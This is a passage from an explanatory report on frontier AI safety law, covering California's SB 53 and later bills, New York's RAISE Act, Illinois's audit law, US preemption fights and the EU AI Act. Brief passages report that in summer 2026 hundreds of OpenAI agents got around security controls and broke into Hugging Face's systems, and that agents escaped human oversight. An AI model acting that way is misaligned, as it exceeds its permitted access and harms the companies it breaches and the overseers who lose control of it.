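The remedies for whistleblowers are stronger than the rest of the law. An employee who sues needs to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

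### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can seek fines under the act, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. A single fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that can face one. The act gives the state no power to stop a release.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is much lower than under SB 1047, but SB 1047's fines depended on actual harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for failing to publish a framework, even if nothing has gone wrong. The fine may not matter much to a company that expects to earn billions from a new model, and an accusation of breaking the law may cost it more in lost business.

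### What the legislature removed

SB 53 lost many of its stricter provisions in the summer of 2025. In July, the privacy committee added yearly independent audits to check whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give auditors time to learn the work, but by September the bill no longer required them. The committee's September analysis attributes the changes to efforts to satisfy the bill's opponents. The table compares the summer drafts with the law.

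| | Drafts of summer 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that brings the fuller duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Assessments of internal-use risk | Published | Summarised for the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower cover | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle critical safety risks |
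| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law broader. The July draft of SB 53 would also have required developers to disclose truthfully whether they could still shut down models under their control, and SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. The final law includes neither requirement.

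Despite the concessions, two industry bodies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill in September, and the state's chamber of commerce wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported the bill. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the latest changes.

Losing the audits did the most damage to the original design. The working group had wanted outsiders to check companies' claims, and the audits would have made this mandatory. Under the final law, a developer must describe how it uses third parties, but one that hardly uses them can say so. The usual worry about premature rules did not apply to the audits, because an auditor would have compared a company's conduct with the company's own protocol, and the state would not have needed to know which safety measures work.

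### The first alleged breach

The law took effect at the start of 2026, and its first public test came within weeks. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards meant to stop models with a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Fortune reported that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the high-risk level, but according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing it.

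OpenAI rejected this reading, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, it had said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. The company told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

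The Midas Project has the better argument on timing. An ambiguous promise does little to restrain a release if the company can settle its meaning in the document announcing that release. But the ambiguity also makes the promise hard to enforce, because a court would have to decide what the framework meant and whether OpenAI's explanation clarified or changed it. A material change would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

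The disclosures let The Midas Project compare two of OpenAI's public documents and find an apparent mismatch, which would have been much harder if OpenAI had published neither. The group could not see which safeguards were running inside the company, so its central allegation was about what OpenAI "appeared" to have done. An auditor or a state inspector could have established what OpenAI did, but not what the promise meant.

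When Fortune asked about the complaint, the Attorney General's office said it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". An investigation was only a possibility at that stage. If a court found against OpenAI, the penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how severe the violations were and how long they lasted.

### The incidents of 2026

The reporting rules faced a harder test in the summer, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the lawyer Goli Mahdavi in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), hundreds of agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

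Pho had reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the page introducing her bill to strengthen the law, says more cautiously that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the reporting threshold. Either way, she points out, much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies that chose to disclose them. SB 53 was supposed to replace voluntary disclosure, but it had not done so for the most important events.

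Other states turned to older laws. After an AI security breach, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI and argued that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Those laws can apply regardless of the model's size and even if no one was injured. But they were not written for AI, and they don't require developers to report regularly to the state.

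In November 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still had to strengthen the evaluation of models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely and builds better versions of itself, possibly very fast. SB 53 does not mention recursive self-improvement. Singer and colleagues also treated some basic questions as still open, including how detailed a safety framework should be and how officials should prioritize incident information.

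They still called the law a "critical first step". Several of them have a stake in that judgement, so their criticisms carry more weight than their praise. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report behind SB 53, and Cuéllar was one of its leaders. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates, and another contributor, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law.

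### Is the floor too low?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He was arguing that the law should have been easy for OpenAI to follow, but his description is also the main complaint against the law. A developer breaks it by falling short of an ambitious plan but not by faithfully following a poor one.

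*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues for a minimum standard. ARI prefers the approach in the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. ARI would also let government agencies turn the industry's best practices into binding standards. It adds that SB 53 is hard to update because only the legislature can change its definitions.

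Defenders of the law rely on the evidence dilemma that Singer and colleagues describe. If officials had fixed a set of tests in 2025, some would probably be useless by now, and companies might still be running them because the law required it. Disclosure lets companies improve their methods as they learn. Wiener thought the bill struck "the right balance" between innovation and safety. The legislature acknowledged in the act that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, and that further laws might be necessary.

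This is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason for having no minimum at all, because a duty to take reasonable precautions, like the one in SB 1047, can adapt as methods improve. It also doesn't explain why the law collects so little of the evidence it was meant to produce. For example, requiring developers to report a theft of weights only after someone is hurt doesn't obviously protect innovation.

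The whistleblower provisions raise a similar problem because their special protections leave out most engineers and all contractors, including outside experts whom a developer hires to test its models. The law preserves California's general whistleblower statute, which covers other employees who report a violation of the law, so an ordinary engineer could report that the company had broken its own framework. But SB 53 makes few dangerous things illegal. An engineer who believes that the framework itself is reckless has no violation to report, and needs the special protection that the law reserves for safety staff.

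The legislature has since returned to outside checks. In August 2026 it approved SB 813, state senator Jerry McNerney's bill to create a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. The bill became law on 9 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records. While it was pending, McNerney's office said it would take effect only if the state also enacted AB 1405, a companion bill to register AI auditors and set standards for their independence.

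### The bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, California lawmakers introduced several bills that go well beyond disclosure. One of them, AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. In *RTFB*, a detailed commentary on the bills, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. It would also define large developers by their spending on frontier AI research and development instead of their revenue, with a threshold of $100 million a year.

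AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. Recursive self-improvement would count as one of those risks. The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the losses of control in summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

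Its biggest change is that the state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers and check them. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an evaluator could look at the safeguards directly, whereas the Midas Project had to infer their absence from published documents. The Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

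State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow AI companies down when their models' abilities outpace their safety work. Newsweek reports that developers would have to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent reviewers would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research.

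A limit on the share of computing power would be easier to get around than a limit on the total. If a company may spend 40% of its computing power on research, it can double its research by doubling its data centres. The limit's effect would also depend heavily on how officials classify the work, since a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable. Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, reads SB 27 as also allowing absolute limits on how far and how fast capabilities advance. He acknowledges that its key provisions will attract serious objections and writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that risk is worth taking because self-improving AI may be less than a year away.

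Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project are sponsoring both bills. Some employees of the companies the bills would regulate have also publicly backed them. One OpenAI employee, who writes under the name Roon, liked AB 1 but had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its limits on shares of computing power.

A third bill, SB 11, would go further by imposing a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. Mowshowitz also mentions SB 13, which he believes would build on AB 1.

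None of these bills is law. Lawmakers will start work on them in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026). A draft federal law could override some of the bills' provisions if Congress passes it first.

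## New York, Illinois and the dispute over a US federal rule

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53 into their own statutes, and CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. New York's legislature first passed a much stricter law and then gave up its main provision, while Illinois restored the independent audits that California had dropped. The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not yet passed a federal rule to replace the state laws.

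### New York's lost ban on dangerous releases

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a frontier model. It also prohibited them from deploying one if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

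The bill was broader than SB 53 in two other ways. "Deploying" a model included using it in-house for anything other than development, testing or legal compliance, so a company could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house. The bill also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a court could order a developer to stop a violation.

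Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text but kept some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

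In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The objection had some merit, because the bill did not define "unreasonable risk" and a developer might have learned what the term meant only in court. The legislature could have fixed this by defining the term or letting an agency define it, but the amendments removed the duty instead.

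The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as SB 53 does. It has no ban on deployment, no general duty to have safeguards and no clause on distillation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, compared with 15 days in California. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. But New York also adopted California's narrow list of incidents, and dropped a 2025 provision that would have required developers to report any theft of model weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

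Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the law at the developers' expense. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, naming their owners and contacts, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is closer to company registration than to a licence, and the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. The office's power to write rules matters more, because it can consider new reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident, without going back to the legislature.

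### Illinois brings back the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) in 2026. The law has the same definitions as California's SB 53 and similar whistleblower protections, but uses New York's 72-hour deadline and maximum fines. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027 and have a safety framework from January 2028.

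Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, also starting in 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety and may see unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

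The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, so the audit can detect broken commitments but does not fix a weak framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient.

| | California (SB 53) | New York, as passed in 2025 | New York, final | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
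| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of weights | Reportable after death or injury | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable after death or injury | Reportable after death or injury |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, first / later violation | $1 million / $1 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million | $1 million / $3 million |

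The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by John Bailey, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This is accurate for the duties they share, but Illinois's audit goes beyond transparency by requiring verification. Like SB 53's defenders, Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument is weak against the ban New York dropped, because the ban did not prescribe particular tests.

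### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after an attempt in Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI laws failed. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains, the order told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also threatened states with the loss of federal funding.

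An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot overturn a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order therefore worked mainly by making states fear a lawsuit or a cut in funds. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits it with rolling back or narrowing legislation in several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, but notes that it did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

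Even this partial success may not be due entirely to the order. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that state governors had themselves vetoed or derailed earlier, broader bills because they thought them too onerous for the industry. Lawmakers then introduced narrower bills. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before.

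In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the federal standard it wanted, which would override state rules. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration defended the framework by pointing to "woke" laws in Democratic states, including Colorado's AI act and the RAISE Act. Whether or not that label suits Colorado's law, which concerns bias in automated decisions, it is a poor description of the RAISE Act, a New York statute about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

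### From overriding state law to building on it

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious attempt to write the standard. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the draft would essentially make the three states' regime federal. In exchange, it would preempt, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an unnamed safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

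In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill included risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Its uniform standards were meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

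That month a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate's leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and federal minimum requirements that states could exceed. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), the signatories argued that the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped human oversight, showed that voluntary transparency was not enough.

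The proposals that followed are much closer to the letter than to the June draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them on 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

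| Proposal | What it would require | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Disclosure, modelled on the three state laws | Overrides state and local laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, never introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards; the government can block a model | Stronger state laws stand | New version from Trahan; Obernolte has not joined it |
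| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluation and government approval before release | Stronger state laws stand | Introduced by Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Binding safety standards and government testing before internal use or release; the government can block a model | Stronger state laws stand | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a model can be released unless an official blocks it in time, whereas the MONITOR Act prohibits release until an official approves it. An understaffed regulator would therefore let dangerous models through under the first bill and delay harmless ones under the second.

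The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those parts would apply from December 2028.

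None of these proposals is law. Any that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, which makes stricter bills more likely to reach a vote, but Trump could still veto them.

The companies' lobbying has been harder to follow. OpenAI has endorsed the matching state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent. Four months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had called for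 government to block such releases.

### The administration in autumn 2026

The White House changed its tone several times that autumn. In mid-September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. At the end of the month, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favoured self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom was signing another round of AI laws at the same time.

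In early October Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence. In November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The administration's actions have been more consistent than its statements. Hashim and colleagues reported that by early December the task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also wrote that the MONITOR Act's system of approvals would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The administration had set out to defeat burdensome state rules, but it was now asking for outside auditors a year before Illinois would. However, the White House can change this arrangement whenever it wants,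 and developers and the public have no statute to hold it to.

### The case for one national rule

UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* recounts the executive order's argument that fifty different regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This argument is currently weak for frontier models. Only three states have laws on them, MultiState found the laws' definitions and requirements nearly identical, and most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. One framework can serve all three states, and a developer that meets the 72-hour reporting deadline also meets the 15-day one. If the same missed report broke all three laws, the fines for a first violation would total at most $3 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that could be fined.

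The argument for a federal rule will become stronger if state laws diverge. California's AB 1 would lower the compute threshold and put state evaluators inside companies, and other states might set different thresholds and choose their own evaluators.

Courts read the US Constitution as forbidding states to burden interstate trade excessively, even where Congress has not acted. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the investor Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that bills like those in California and New York risk breaking this rule, because they impose costs across the country that far outweigh their local benefits. They think Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer make the political argument that a few large states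 are imposing their will on everyone else.

A state law can be constitutional even if it affects business in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms it affected were outside California. Publishing a safety framework is also a light burden, and readers in every state can use it. The objection to out-of-state effects is more serious for laws that control how models are developed. If California ordered a company to suspend a training run, people in Texas couldn't use the model either, and they would have had no vote on the decision.

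National security is the best reason for a federal role. Federal agencies hold classified information about weapons and foreign intelligence services, which a state emergency office cannot see and so cannot use to test a model. OpenAI made a similar argument against SB 1047. This argument supports adding federal duties, but it doesn't explain why state duties should end. Illinois already allows its officials to pass incident reports to the federal government. The three state laws also don't slow American developers much in a race with China, since none of them lets a state delay a release because a model is dangerous.

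### The case for state action

States have acted while Congress has not. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he told reporters that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that inaction in Congress gives states no authority to fill the gap with sweeping laws. This is true, but states already have their own power to protect residents, within constitutional limits, until a valid federal law displaces it.

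The state laws are slow to take effect, however. New York passed its bill in 2025, but the law does not start until 2027, and the first audits in Illinois will not take place until 2028 or later. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but a federal bill passed in early 2027 could supersede both laws.

States can also try different rules and let others learn from the results. Singer and colleagues expect California's experience to provide real-world evidence for federal policy. This argument conflicts somewhat with the defence against the patchwork complaint, because near-identical laws add little to companies' costs but also give policymakers little to compare. The useful comparisons will come from the few differences, such as Illinois's audits and New York's rule-writing office. WilmerHale counts California, Connecticut and Virginia as states with official schemes for independent AI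 verification, so there may soon be several ways of auditing to compare.

A federal floor would keep most of the benefits on both sides, because it would cover developers everywhere and bring in federal expertise while letting states go further. It would not give companies the single rulebook they want, which is a real drawback if state laws diverge. But a preemptive law would end state protections immediately, and the federal ones replacing them might be weaker or slow to start.

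New York and Illinois have already passed laws that let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois extends this option to its act's other requirements, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits.

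## The European Union: risk duties across a model's life

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. If they don't, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them or have a model taken off the market. Newsom's veto of SB 1047, two months after the Act entered into force, kept a similar duty out of California law.

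### Rules for models and rules for uses

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the uses people make of AI. It is strict about uses it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or marking exams. A company that sells hiring software must check its data, keep records and arrange for human oversight, whether or not the software runs on a frontier model. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer, whatever its customers do with the model. Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored the setting in which people used a system, which the EU's rules for high-risk uses take into account.

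In 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission had proposed amendments after consultations in 2025 revealed problems with implementing the Act. The postponed rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

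The amending law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. As of 27 July 2026, the European Commission's text shows no amendments to *Article 51*, which sets out which models pose systemic risk, or *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure. Reports that Europe has delayed its AI law are therefore mostly about the rules on uses of AI.

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model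 poses systemic risk.

### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is vaguer and much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk.

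The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors such as its number of users and the tools it can operate. A scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June 2026, can alert it to such models.

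A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission that a model will cross the threshold. Under its guidelines, the European Commission expects evidence of what the model can do, such as test results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The developer has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use safeguards as an argument. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer cannot avoid the rules by citing a filter that refuses such requests, because the filter is one of the precautions the rules are meant to secure.

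What counts as "most advanced" changes over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have been near the frontier in 2024, but its developer would have a good case for an exemption today. Exemptions partly solve the problem of a fixed threshold that covers more models every year, but each developer must argue its own case and the Commission must assess every one. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As of July 2026, the Act still had the original figure.

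Companies that modify someone else's model can become responsible for it too. Under the guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 3 × 10^25. If the company modifying a systemic-risk model doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a ninth of the cutoff in the example. A customer can therefore take on duties because the developer kept its compute figure secret. Someone who removes a model's safeguards would fall below both cutoffs, because doing so takes far less compute.

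### When the duties begin

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the two weeks can start before training begins. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must still monitor its total compute during training. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the developer.

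In its guidelines, the Commission says the duties to assess and reduce risk start with the large pre-training run, not the small experimental runs before it. It asks providers to assess risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The guidelines are in some tension here, because they also date a developer's obligations from the moment the model meets the condition for systemic risk. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations spread evenly over twelve weeks would pass 10^25 after about nine days, so the two readings hardly differ. A run of 1.2 × 10^25 over the same period would not pass the threshold until the tenth week. If the duties began only then, most of the training would happen before they applied. The Commission evidently wants to avoid this, which is why it asks for estimates in advance and encourages developers to talk to it informally during training.

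SB 1047 would have required safeguards to be ready before training. The EU requires a disclosure before training, and its safety duty begins when training starts. The difference is smaller in practice, at least for security, because a developer that must protect a model from theft from the first day of training has to build the protection beforehand.

### The four duties

Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

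- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise from developing the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

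The AI Office interprets "serious incident" to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. Unlike in California, a theft counts even if nobody has been hurt. The term also covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights.

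Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and the guidelines say only that measures should be effective, adequate and proportionate. Developers needed more concrete guidance, which a code of practice provides.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It always requires signatories to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

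For each of these, the signatory decides in advance what level of risk it will accept by defining tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. On cyberattacks, for example, a signatory might set one tier at helping a beginner carry out a known attack and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network unaided. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model can do, so that the signatory plans for that tier before reaching it. The signatory then tests the model, works out which tier it has reached, and judges whether the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place and a margin for error. If it isn't, the signatory must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

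All of this goes into a safety framework. It describes the tiers and the reasons for them, the safeguards each tier triggers, when during development the company will run extra tests, and who inside the company is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the company will reach the next tier. A signatory must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. Since the company can notify the Commission two weeks after learning that a model will cross the threshold, it may not finish the framework until six weeks after learning this, by which time training may be well under way.

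The framework covers the signatory's general approach. For each model, the signatory must also give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model and its behavior, sets out the test results and safeguards, and explains why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Signatories generally have to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

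The Code gives fixed deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

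The deadline for reporting a stolen model is shorter than the one for reporting a death. A stolen copy can spread within days, and it may take longer to establish what part a model played in someone's death.

Much of this resembles SB 53, and under either system a lax company could try to set its thresholds too high. But in the EU the framework is only evidence that the company has met a statutory duty, and the AI Office can find that evidence inadequate. California does better on public disclosure, because the Code requires companies to send the full documents to the AI Office but to publish summaries only where these would help to assess or reduce risk.

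### Who signed, and what refusing means

The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice. Its first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

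A company that refuses to sign the Code must still show the AI Office that it meets the same duties, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining any gaps. According to the guidelines, it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the company works. It also cannot cite commitments under the Code to argue for a lower fine if it breaks the law. Signing gives only limited protection, because the Code is just a way to demonstrate compliance. Official European technical standards, once they exist, will give more, because a developer who follows them will be legally presumed to have complied.

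The AI Office also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. That promise ended on 2 August 2026.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

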